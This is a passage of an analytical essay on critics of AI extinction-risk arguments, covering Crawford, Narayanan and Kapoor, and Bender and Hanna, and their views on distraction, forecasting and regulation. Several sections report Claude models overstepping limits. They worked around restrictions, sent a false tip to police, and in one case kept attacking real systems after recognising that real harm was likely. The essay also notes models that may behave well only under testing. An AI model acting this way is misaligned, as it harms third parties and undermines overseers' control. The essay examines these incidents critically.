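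This was a weak test of Crawford's theory. The police could hardly reprimand a program, and the FTC cannot question one under oath, so only the companies were left to blame. Anthropic had also come forward itself. The outcome might be different after an accident that a company denied, or one in which a hospital, a software supplier and a model each played some part. Criticism alone also does a company little harm. According to Aydogan, the task force's statement named no penalties, and by early December neither the FTC nor the Commission had announced any. A company is more likely to avoid responsibility through secrecy, the method Cathy O'Neil described. The Philadelphia police would probably never have known where the tip came from if Anthropic had kept quiet.

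### Two explanations for the same event

Anthropic's account contains some of the language Crawford objects to. Claude is the subject of every item in its list of failures. The company attributes most of the behavior to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task as given, which sounds like a character flaw. But Anthropic also reported its own part, including the gap in the instructions. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026), the company thought clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures. It switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations and began to change how it trains its models.

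An earlier set of incidents shows why investigators need both kinds of explanation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four cases in which Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems during hacking exercises, all from one outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests and the connection was real. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concluded that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". Crawford would probably agree, since on this reading people made a mistake and the software followed its instructions.

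Anthropic then edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the model, Claude Mythos 5, was not in a simulation, and had it continue from there. Anthropic found that the model acknowledged real harm had become more likely but attacked anyway. So fixing the connection would not have fixed everything, because the model was also too willing to attack. The company called the models' actions misaligned, meaning that they went against what it wanted, but added that the models never strayed from the exercises and in some cases tried to stop.

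Crawford writes in the introduction to *Atlas of AI*, as quoted in Beer's *AI as extraction (part 2)*, that AI systems "are not autonomous, rational, or able to discern anything" without extensive training or rules. This is true of Mythos 5, which learned what it does from training. But an investigator would still need to study the model's behavior, or they would miss half of what went wrong. Anthropic is responsible for that half too, since it trained the model. Someone whose dog bites a visitor may have both left the gate open and raised a vicious dog, and describing the dog's temper does not excuse the owner for either.

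### Warnings that accuse someone

Most warnings about losing control of AI treat companies as responsible for what their machines do. In Bostrom's story, the disaster begins when engineers build a machine without knowing how to give it the right goal. The pause letter called for laboratories to stop training larger models and for governments to make developers liable for harm. Such warnings can increase accountability by making it harder to claim later that nobody could have foreseen the danger, especially for a company head who has signed a public statement about extinction.

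The extinction statement fits Crawford's description better than the letter does. It describes a risk "from AI", lists it next to pandemics, and names nobody who is creating it, which must have made it easier for three heads of laboratories to sign. Her criticism applies even more strongly to people who say that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does. If it is inevitable, no company is to blame for building it, and each can say that a rival would have built it anyway. Crawford ends the book by rejecting this "dogma of inevitability" and asking where people should refuse to use AI. People who want a moratorium on larger models also reject inevitability and could use most of the arguments in her final chapter, although she would choose different things to refuse, such as predictive policing and facial recognition.

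Crawford could still object that officials in 2026 held companies to account for only one sort of harm. The FTC's demands covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and nothing in the reporting suggests that the agency asked how much the companies' data workers earn or where their minerals come from. But fear of superintelligence doesn't explain this omission. The FTC's job is to protect American consumers, so it would have had little reason to ask Anthropic about tin mines in Indonesia even if nobody had been worried about superintelligence.

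## Narayanan and Kapoor on why extinction risk should not steer policy

In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer the argument for extinction risk more directly than O'Neil, Broussard or Crawford did. They give it one chapter of eight, "Is Advanced AI an Existential Threat?", and accept much of it. They consider artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most economically important tasks as well as any person, a "serious long-term possibility". But they doubt that such a system would take over, and they think governments would do harm by restricting AI to prevent a takeover. Most of what they have said about extinction risk as a distraction is in their essays.

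### The chapter's six steps

*Six principles for thinking about AI risk* (Understanding AI, 2024), a sympathetic review, divides the chapter into six principles and quotes it at length. The chapter begins with a ladder of generality. At the bottom are machines that do one job, such as tabulating a census. Programmable computers are higher because nobody has to build a new machine for each job. Machine learning is higher still because people only have to collect examples, not write a new program. The newest rung is the chatbot, which needs only an instruction in plain English. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that AI becomes general gradually, with no threshold at which it suddenly becomes something else.

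The history is accurate, but a ladder shows the order of the steps, not how fast anyone climbs them. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that nobody knows how many rungs are left, which is hard to reconcile with their belief that "we're not very high up on the ladder yet".

People who fear a sudden jump usually expect it to come from AI that improves AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that programmers have been automating their own work for decades. Compilers spared them from writing in binary code, and cloud services let them set up a server in a few clicks. They expect AI to speed up research in the same gradual way.

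But all the earlier tools left the hardest part to people. Suppose tools do 90 percent of a laboratory's work instantly. People still have to do the other 10 percent, so research can go at most ten times as fast. At 99 percent the limit is a hundred times as fast, and at 100 percent human speed no longer limits it. Automation could therefore advance smoothly while research sped up sharply as the last tasks were automated.

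The chapter's third step is about other limits that would remain. Much human knowledge is tacit, and some of it comes only from experiments on people, such as drug trials and changes in tax policy. An AI can't get this knowledge by thinking harder. Self-driving cars are the main example. Many companies had prototypes by the late 2010s, but progress then slowed because the rare situations that cars handle badly turn up only on real streets.

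This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon run a hospital by itself, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will get much better at mathematics, hacking or AI research, where a computer can check a proof or run a program in seconds. Narayanan and Kapoor later drew a similar distinction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades of the same kind of trial and improvement. A dangerous AI might need only the skills that are quick to learn.

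In the fourth step, Narayanan and Kapoor reply to the idea of a machine that out-thinks everyone. They argue that humans owe their power to technology more than to their brains, since prehistoric people could shape their surroundings only slightly better than animals could. In their view, AI is one more technology that adds to this power. "We are the 'superintelligent' beings", they write, and they see no reason why AI acting alone should be more capable than people acting with its help.

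The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), objects that this is true by construction, because every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people with AI. The comparison means little when the person contributes nothing, as was the case in chess by about 2013. Garry Kasparov, who began promoting teams of a person and a computer after losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, was still arguing in 2017 that they beat the strongest computer alone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the example but attribute it to speed, which they think seldom matters outside games. *AI is Not Normal Technology* gives a good counterexample, the prediction of protein structures. Lack of speed was not holding people back there, yet their accuracy stalled at about 40 percent, while the program AlphaFold reached about 90.

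The comparison also assumes that the AI helping people remains trustworthy. If the same training fault made all the leading models untrustworthy, people would lose that help just when they needed it.

Fifth, defenders can use the same tools as attackers. Hackers have long had programs that search software for flaws, but developers run such programs too, usually before release. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that better AI need not favor attackers. How far this applies outside software is uncertain, because a software company can sometimes send out a fix overnight, while a vaccine against a new virus takes months at best.

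Narayanan and Kapoor finally recommend that governments aim their rules at specific threats, because nobody can know which methods would control a superintelligence until somebody builds one. Tighter security in virus laboratories and controls on the materials needed to engineer a virus would help against careless scientists and terrorists as well as AI. These measures are hard to object to, but such rules cover only the threats that someone has thought of, and a machine cleverer than its opponents would presumably look for others. If nobody can test a method of control before a superintelligence exists, that is also a reason to put off building one.

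### Why they distrust the probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor also write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, which was called AI Snake Oil until September 2025. Two months before their book came out, they published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) there. The essay criticizes p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They argue that a government can't use such an estimate to justify a burdensome restriction unless somebody can explain where the number came from.

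An insurer can justify its risk estimates by counting past accidents among similar drivers, but AI has never caused an extinction. Forecasters can learn little from animal extinctions about whether people could lose control of a superintelligence. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids larger than any they have seen hit the Earth, because they have records of thousands of small impacts and a physical theory that connects them to large ones. Nobody has such a theory of AI, so forecasters have only their own judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

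Their best evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. AI experts and superforecasters, people with training and a strong record in forecasting, spent months trying to persuade one another. These were their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
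| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Few of the forecasters changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor also show that forecasters' records on other questions would not reveal who is right. Imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1 percent and so overstates the risk of any rarer event. The second is wrong about roughly one event in a hundred, and only slightly, so the difference between their scores would be too small to distinguish from luck.

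If the lowest probability the second forecaster will give is ε, the average difference per forecast under a standard scoring rule is about ε², and the number of forecasts needed to detect it grows as 1/ε⁴. For a floor of 1 percent that comes to about a hundred million forecasts. (The two are forecasting different events in this example. If they forecast the same ones, much of the luck would cancel out and roughly a hundred thousand might be enough, which is still hopelessly many.)

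Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of extinction risk are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in safety circles a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment. Narayanan and Kapoor think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, so they set aside the reasons forecasters might guess too low.

In *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), the host of the podcast Doom Debates accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. The criticism mostly doesn't apply, since Narayanan and Kapoor say they have no objection in principle to giving probabilities for unique events. They object to governments acting on estimates of extinction risk from AI. Hickman, who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, disagreed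 with them in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), arguing that probabilities for rare and unprecedented events can be useful for policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor are convincing about how poor the estimates are. But they admit that forecasters might be wrong in either direction, so the poor estimates don't show that the risk is low. With eight billion people alive, a 0.38 percent chance of extinction amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000. A government that can't tell which chance is closer to the truth can't conclude that it is safe to do nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to act, through policies that help across the whole range of estimates.

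In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor added that catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals is a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compared it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers briefly gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 and then ruled out with better measurements. They contrasted it with nuclear war, where more observation would not remove the uncertainty. oliviahelens thinks AI belongs with nuclear war, because the outcome depends on billions of decisions people have not yet made. Both views are partly right, since researchers can find out a lot about how models behave but not what companies and armies will do with them. Even if the asteroid comparison holds, astronomers took the 2 percent chance seriously while they waited for better data.

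### Why they would rather spread AI than restrict it

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose what they call nonproliferation, or limiting the number of people and organizations that can get powerful AI. Governments might do this by licensing developers or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that nonproliferation would fail because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need harsher and harsher measures to keep up.

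Narayanan and Kapoor also think that restricting AI models to a few licensed companies would make people less safe. Those companies would face less competition and gain power over everyone who depended on them. If thousands of products ran on the same model, one flaw would expose them all, as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s. Only the companies' own researchers could study the models closely. And if someone stole a restricted model, a country that had relied on the restriction would have few other defenses.

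Their alternative is *resilience*, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Most of the measures they list would be useful whatever happens with AI, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical experts in government. They also list open models and a variety of regulators, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to pursue such measures cautiously and be ready to change course. Relying on a change of course is a weakness in the plan, because nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it.

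In 2024 they had gone further and written that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, asked how they could be confident of this if the risk was so hard to estimate. Their principle about the burden of proof doesn't resolve his objection, because it only determines who has to justify a policy and leaves open whether people would be safer without it.

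The journalist Derek Thompson later argued that AI's unpredictable abilities justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They wrote that nuclear controls worked to some extent because a bomb requires enriched uranium, but that AI has no comparable bottleneck and open models are only months behind the best closed ones. They also noted that the American government once tried to restrict encryption software, which later made online banking possible.

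Narayanan and Kapoor were less absolute than before. They called export controls on chips a modest step and accepted that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare. If a few months of delay are worth having, their disagreement with Thompson is partly about how much delay governments can get and what they would have to give up for it.

### What they say about distraction and motive

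Narayanan and Kapoor came closest to the distraction argument in March 2023, when they replied to the pause letter, days after it appeared, with *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed with the signatories that misinformation, jobs and safety were important subjects, but complained that in each case the letter described a speculative danger and ignored the harm AI was already doing. They wrote that this distracted from the real issues and helped the companies the letter was supposed to regulate.

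Narayanan and Kapoor were making the attention claim and half of the motive claim, since they said companies would benefit but not that companies had started the alarm. They were writing so soon after the letter that they could hardly have had evidence that it had reduced attention to anything.

The book's case doesn't depend on either claim. Its chapter on hype does blame companies, along with researchers and journalists, but for exaggerating what AI products can do. In the essay on probabilities, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute high estimates to the beliefs and friendships of the people who make them, not to profit. In 2025 they noted that some opponents of California's AI safety bill were self-interested companies. That doesn't refute the motive claim, but it counts against the view that the whole industry wants such laws.

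Their later version of the attention claim is narrower. They argue that relying on restrictions draws attention away from sturdier defenses, such as email filters and checks on orders placed with biology suppliers. They also write that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, job losses, surveillance and inequality are far more important than catastrophe. Because this ranking depends on that premise, someone who expects superintelligence soon has no reason to accept it.

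Narayanan and Kapoor even say it would be a good outcome if fear of AI added urgency to preventing pandemics, on which governments have long spent too little.

### What changed after the first edition

The September 2025 paperback has a new preface and epilogue. *AI_SNAKE_OIL* (2026), by an unfriendly reader, quotes the preface and objects that it is practically an endorsement. In the preface, Narayanan and Kapoor say they use generative AI heavily, especially for programming, and find it hard to imagine going back. They also warn that the code can contain subtle bugs. These remarks are warmer about chatbots than the book's title suggests, but they have little bearing on extinction.

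*AI as Normal Technology* changed Narayanan and Kapoor's position more. They call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades. They accept that its capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. But they think people can use familiar methods, such as monitoring, restricted access and automatic shutoffs, to prevent it from gaining *power*, meaning the ability to change its surroundings. They leave military AI out of the analysis, which is a large omission in an argument about catastrophe.

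They also expect dangerous systems to fail early. Suppose someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it an important job. Anthropic's experience in 2026 fits this only in part. After Claude sent forms to the police and the State Department, the company cut off live internet access and started changing how it trains its models, but it had given them that access before it knew how they would behave. Early trials are also less informative if a system behaves well only while people are testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor know that leading models already show some deception, and they regard it as an engineering problem.

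Scott Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research and becomes superintelligent. He was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor said so little about self-improvement. They replied in a September 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology. They did not expect self-improvement to produce superintelligence, because an AI that redesigned itself would still face regulation, slow institutions and other obstacles outside its own design. But they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved self-improvement.

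By 2026 the footnote had become part of the thesis. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful unless or until there is a discontinuity. The summary in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) gives self-improvement as an example of one. Narayanan told the audience that he was not losing sleep over it. An August essay, which Narayanan and Kapoor list in *At a glance*, reports early evidence from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. The book described self-improvement as an old process that gave no special cause for alarm, but their reassurance now depends on its not going too far.

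Some of their other predictions are easier to test. According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan said he would change his evaluation significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. The agents of 2026 can do much of what such an assistant would, but people can still dispute whether they are reliable enough to count. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. oliviahelens cites the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that language models have passed the median member of the public and could match superforecasters by mid-2027. Matching superforecasters would not refute the prediction, but it would make it harder to defend.

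### Defenders and attackers in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the book that AI for finding software flaws had improved security on balance, and they expected defenders to keep the advantage as it got better. Large improvements in the AI have since put this claim to a serious test. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credited most of the surge to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4 percent.

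With the share steady and twice as many flaws recorded, the number exploited also doubles. It works out at roughly 1,400 in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. But most of these flaws were probably in the software before anyone recorded them, and an attacker could have found them first. If defenders repaired most of the extra ones in time, software may have become safer even though attackers also found more flaws to exploit.

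Much therefore depends on repairs. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any full year before 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Others have not kept up. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses AI to find flaws in other people's software and publishes a ledger of the results. In a critical review covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, which means about 4 percent had been fixed. Some of the reports may have been recent, but until somebody repairs a flaw, an attacker with a similar model may find it too.

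The prediction has held up fairly well for companies with enough engineers to fix the flaws AI finds, but it looks doubtful for everyone else. Attackers and defenders have the same tools for finding flaws, as Narayanan and Kapoor said they would. But a defender then has to write a fix, test it and get users to install it, while an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw.

Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated much of this in May 2026, when they wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI might "once again upset the offense-defense balance". They said schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies were at real risk, and called for public investment in defending them. The repair figures support that advice. They also support temporarily restricting any model that is very good at finding flaws, to give defenders a head start before its release.

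## Bender and Hanna on extinction talk as a ruse

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly treat people who fear extinction as sincere but mistaken. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna are less charitable. Their book *The AI Con* opens in Washington in late 2023, at the eighth of nine "insight forums" that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held to inform senators about AI. The guests included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, a co-founder of Anthropic, OpenAI's "Head of Preparedness", civil rights groups and venture capitalists. Schumer began by asking everyone for their p(doom) and their "p(hope)". The estimates ranged from 0 to 90 percent.

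Bender and Hanna think this was the wrong question, because for some people in Detroit doom has already arrived. In January 2020 police there arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters. A facial recognition search of 49 million photographs had matched his driver's license to a frame of surveillance video from a theft. The detectives did not admit the mistake until Williams held the picture next to his face. In February 2023 police arrested Porcha Woodruff because of another false match, to footage of someone stealing a car. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, but the person in the footage was not visibly pregnant. She began having contractions during the eleven hours police held her. Williams and Woodruff are both Black, as are most known victims of such errors.

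The book's other examples include apps that teenagers use to make fake nude pictures of classmates, and the Gospel, a system that helped the Israeli military pick targets in Gaza much faster. Bender and Hanna contrast these uses of AI with estimates of p(doom), which they consider fantasy.

The arrests are shocking, but the forum is a weak example of the neglect of present harms. It was one of nine that Schumer held, and the others dealt with subjects such as work, elections, privacy and copyright. After this one, he wrote that AI poses "both immediate and long-term risks". In the May 2026 podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) brought up the same forum to show, with regret, that the Senate was paying attention to extinction.

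### Heroes, advertising and distraction

Bender and Hanna call the language of p(doom) "a ruse to keep us focused on imaginary scenarios", which leaves people "too distracted to see the daily harms being done in its name". They make several related claims, each of which could be true without the others.

Bender and Hanna guess that p(doom) appeals to lawmakers, investors and executives partly because it lets them see themselves as heroes saving humanity. In 2026 Bender applied this guess to Senator Bernie Sanders, who had started to warn about extinction. The guess may well be right, since most people like to think their work is important, including firefighters and campaigners against facial recognition, but it doesn't help to decide whose warnings are true.

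The advertising claim is that extinction talk makes AI companies look powerful, "if not godlike", since only an extraordinary product could end the world. This is part of the motive claim, and evidence for it would have to come from investors and customers. The distraction claim is the attention claim, which concerns the public. Either effect could occur without the other. A senator might feel heroic at a forum that no investor heard about, and an investor might be impressed by a warning but still be angry about wrongful arrests.

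The words "ruse" and "con" suggest that somebody is lying. But Bender and Hanna concede on the next page that people who sell AI sometimes seem to believe their own marketing, and add that "what really matters is that they can sell it that way". Their argument therefore doesn't depend on proving that executives are insincere. If extinction talk makes reporters overlook wrongful arrests, it does so whether or not Sam Altman is really worried. Bender and Hanna do need evidence of how the talk affects sales and public attention, and their first chapter gives examples of harm but no measurements of either.

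The concession that some people who warn about extinction are sincere means that somebody has to consider their reasons, which would be unnecessary if they were all lying. *Review: The AI Con* (Grossman, 2025), a favorable review, reports Bender and Hanna's conclusion that hype doesn't have to be true to do harm. That is correct, but a true warning could also distract people, and it would still be true despite the harm.

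It is also unclear what some of the best-known people giving these warnings are selling. Bender and Hanna describe how Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students auctioned a company with no product to Google for $44 million in 2012. Muldowney (2025), in *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*, an article for Bender and Hanna's newsletter, counts Hinton among doomers with "vested industry interests". But Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, which someone protecting an interest in the industry would be unlikely to do.

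### How the distraction is supposed to work

Hanna and Bender described the mechanism more fully in a February 2024 essay for Scientific American, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (titled "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction" in print). They begin with company research. Microsoft published a 155-page paper that claimed to find "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, and OpenAI wrote that its systems could solve problems that were not in their training data. Outsiders could not check this because OpenAI would not describe the data. Doomers then cite such papers as evidence that dangerous machines are coming, and the companies use similar reports to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Their example of the result is the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which Hanna and Bender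 call toothless.

Meanwhile, Bender and Hanna write, landlords, courts and hospitals use software that discriminates, and employers use programs that deprive workers of wages they are owed. Contractors do repetitive and often traumatic work labeling data so that chatbots will not reproduce the worst material they were trained on.

Bender and Hanna's complaint about secrecy is fair. If a company won't say what it trained a model on, outsiders can't tell whether the model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data. But the argument for extinction risk doesn't depend on these papers. Bostrom set it out nine years before Microsoft's paper appeared, when no chatbot was good enough to cite as evidence.

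In March 2024, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others signed an open letter called "Build AI for a Better Future". Bender wrote a parody and described the original as the latest letter from the "AI Safety" crowd. Many people who work on AI safety told her that they had nothing to do with the letter. Bender replied in *"AI safety" is AI hype* (2024) that the rhetoric of doomers and boosters is "nearly indistinguishable", that some people had signed both this letter and the pause letter, and that both groups talk about the technology and ignore the people who build it, sell it and suffer from it.

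Her main example was a TIME article about a report that the American government had commissioned. The report's two lead authors wanted Congress to make it illegal to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power, and suggested a limit just above what companies had used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. They also suggested possible prison terms for anyone who published the inner workings of a powerful model. Bender objected that the limit was conveniently beyond anything yet built, and that the proposals did nothing about the theft of creative work, the exploitation of data workers or the pollution from data centers. She thought they amounted to business as usual, apart from the penalties for publishing models.

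Bender is right about what the proposals left out. But someone who wanted to stop the next model would set the limit just above the newest one, and the companies all intended to build the next model. TIME wrote that the measures would "radically disrupt the AI industry". If Congress had adopted the suggested limit in 2024, it would have outlawed training many of the models these companies have sold since.

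### One camp or two

The sixth chapter of *The AI Con* is titled "I'm Sorry, Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That", after a line spoken by the murderous computer in *2001*. In it, Bender and Hanna treat doomers and boosters as a single camp, much as Crawford treated them as twins. Bender summarized the argument in an interview for KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* (2025). She said that doomers say AI is real, imminent and inevitable, and will kill everyone, while boosters say the same except that it will solve every problem. She called these "the same position with just a different twist at the end". Hanna added that many of the same people move in both circles, and that people who work on alignment, the attempt to make AI do what people want, are often employees of the industry and do not oppose building AI.

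This describes some people well. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement and went on building larger models with the help of their safety researchers. But it doesn't fit Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* made them the most prominent doomers. According to Arc magazine, both put the odds of doom above 95 percent, and they want a worldwide ban of indefinite length on research into the most advanced AI. They wouldn't campaign for a ban if they considered such AI inevitable. Marc Andreessen, an investor and leading booster, expects AI to bring a golden age. *Can Humanity Survive AI* explains that boosters like him worry far more that regulation will stifle it.

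| | What AI could become | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A superintelligence that kills everyone | A worldwide ban on research into the most advanced AI |
| Andreessen | A source of radical abundance | Faster development and little regulation |
| Bender and Hanna | More automation, much of it shoddy | Rules on data, labor and transparency, and refusal of harmful products |

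Doomers and boosters agree about how powerful AI could become but disagree about nearly everything that follows from that. A property developer and the neighbors may likewise agree that a planned tower will be forty stories high without being allies. On what to do about AI, Bender and Hanna are in some ways closer to Yudkowsky than he is to Andreessen. They tell readers to reject the idea that AI is inevitable, and they would hardly regret it if the laboratories closed.

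They have had a chance to answer this objection. In the spring of 2026 Sanders held a panel on AI as an existential threat with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and three other researchers. Sanders complained that there had been no pause in AI development and no international treaty, and said that the richest people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes". He doesn't fit easily into the theory that extinction talk serves the industry, because he accuses its owners by name and as a class. Months earlier, his staff on a Senate committee had published a report that warned of mass job losses and recommended a 32-hour working week, a tax on robots and a doubling of union membership. Muldowney supported many of these ideas, but criticized the report for relying on ChatGPT's analysis and not consulting any workers.

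Bender and Hanna devoted most of a podcast episode to the panel. Hanna was frustrated that Sanders mentioned data centers and labor only in asides. Bender acknowledged that one panelist, David Krueger, sounded as if he was holding the companies accountable, but she found this insidious because it might be how such people had won Sanders over. Their guest, the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, warned progressives against assuming that the enemy of their enemy is their friend. Effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good per dollar and has long funded work on extinction risk, were quarrelling with right-wing technologists and spending heavily on congressional primaries. Bender said that neither side represented the interests of most people.

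Bender and Hanna know that doomers and boosters are fighting, but they think the fight matters less than what both sides leave out. That is a reasonable reason not to join either side. It also means that "two sides of the same coin" describes what both groups ignore, and so no longer supports the suggestion that a demand to shut the laboratories helps them.

Bender also rejected the comparison with nuclear treaties, in which governments make promises about their own actions, because a treaty on AI would have to cover private companies. But the Montreal Protocol of 1987 did affect private companies. Governments agreed to limit the production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the private firms that produced most of those chemicals stopped making them.

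Bender and Hanna also argue against the idea that the two sets of critics should join forces. In a passage from the sixth chapter that Hughey (2025) quotes in *'The AI Con' should be required reading on AI fears*, they object that people working on AI safety are mostly white men from a few rich countries who claim to protect "everyone". They say anyone who joined them to work on racism or poverty would have to keep proving that these subjects mattered, and would have less time to work on them. This is a better argument than the one about the coin. It concerns who sets the agenda in a coalition, and could be correct even if extinction were likely.

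### Alignment, eugenics and the climate

Bender calls alignment a "fool's errand", in part because it directs attention to the software and away from how people use it. Another objection in the sixth chapter, according to a summary by Co-liberative Computing, is that societies have different values, so there is no single set for a machine to match. This is a problem for anyone who wants an AI to settle moral questions, but much of the practical work has a narrower aim, such as getting a program to stop when it reaches a restriction. People did not need to agree on what justice means to see that Claude should not have sent the Philadelphia police a false tip.

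Bender and Hanna also object that alignment presupposes that AI development is inevitable. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog replies in a long and hostile review, *"The AI Con" Con*, that a government can plan for an attack with biological weapons without believing that one is inevitable. Some people who take extinction seriously also criticize alignment research. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much of it, though well meant, speeds up progress toward dangerous abilities. Unlike Bender and Hanna, he fears that the research works well enough to make AI more powerful.

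The sixth chapter also traces the fear of extinction to effective altruism, to the rationalist movement around Yudkowsky, and to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral tasks because so many people may live then. Bender and Hanna call these ideologies "eugenicist in their origins and implications" in *Beyond the Hype*, their summary of the book. One link to eugenics is Julian Huxley, a biologist and eugenicist who popularized the word "transhumanism". Another is Stanford University. According to a passage reprinted in *Best Of Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna's "The AI Con"* (2026), its first president recruited eugenicists as professors, among them Lewis Terman, who adapted an early intelligence test to promote a racial hierarchy.

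Bentham's Bulldog replies that an idea's origins don't show whether it is true, and that effective altruists have funded charities that save about 50,000 lives a year, mostly in poor countries. The first reply is right, but the history of intelligence testing raises a better question about whether "superintelligence" means anything if intelligence is not a single quantity that some people have more of. The argument for extinction risk can be restated to avoid this problem, because it only requires a machine that is better than people at particular things, such as breaking into computers, making plans and persuading others.

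The argument does not require longtermism either. Bender and Hanna make fun of the enormous numbers of future people that longtermists count, but even if those people carry no weight, extinction would kill everyone now alive.

Bender and Hanna see climate change as the urgent threat to humanity, writing in *Beyond the Hype* that "AI is not going to kill us all, but climate change might". In *The ouroboros of hype*, Walters (2025) quotes their complaint that people who care about humanity's future should be "working as hard as possible to build political will to decarbonise", but are instead rushing to build larger models that use more energy. Google and Microsoft have both admitted that AI has left them far from meeting their climate goals.

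Climate change is a stronger case than superintelligence in one respect, because scientists have measured the warming and understand its cause. But AI's contribution to it is fairly small. Data centers of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). That is less than 2 percent of the world's electricity use, though it is growing fast. It also makes little sense to blame the rush to build larger models on people who want to ban them. A ban would do more to limit AI's electricity use than anything the companies have promised.

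*Can Humanity Survive AI* reports that people worried about extinction like to respond by asking whether concern about the long-term effects of climate change distracts from air pollution and oil spills today. Few environmentalists would say it does, partly because burning less fuel helps with both. It is less clear whether AI policy offers as many measures that reduce both extinction risk and present harms.

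### Text without understanding

Bender and Hanna's whole argument depends on the premise that superintelligence is implausible. If it were plausible, they could not call the extinction scenarios imaginary and would have to weigh them against present harms. They reject the possibility outright. When Krueger said in 2026 that he would be surprised if superintelligence took 20 years, Bender said she would be too, because it is "never gonna happen".

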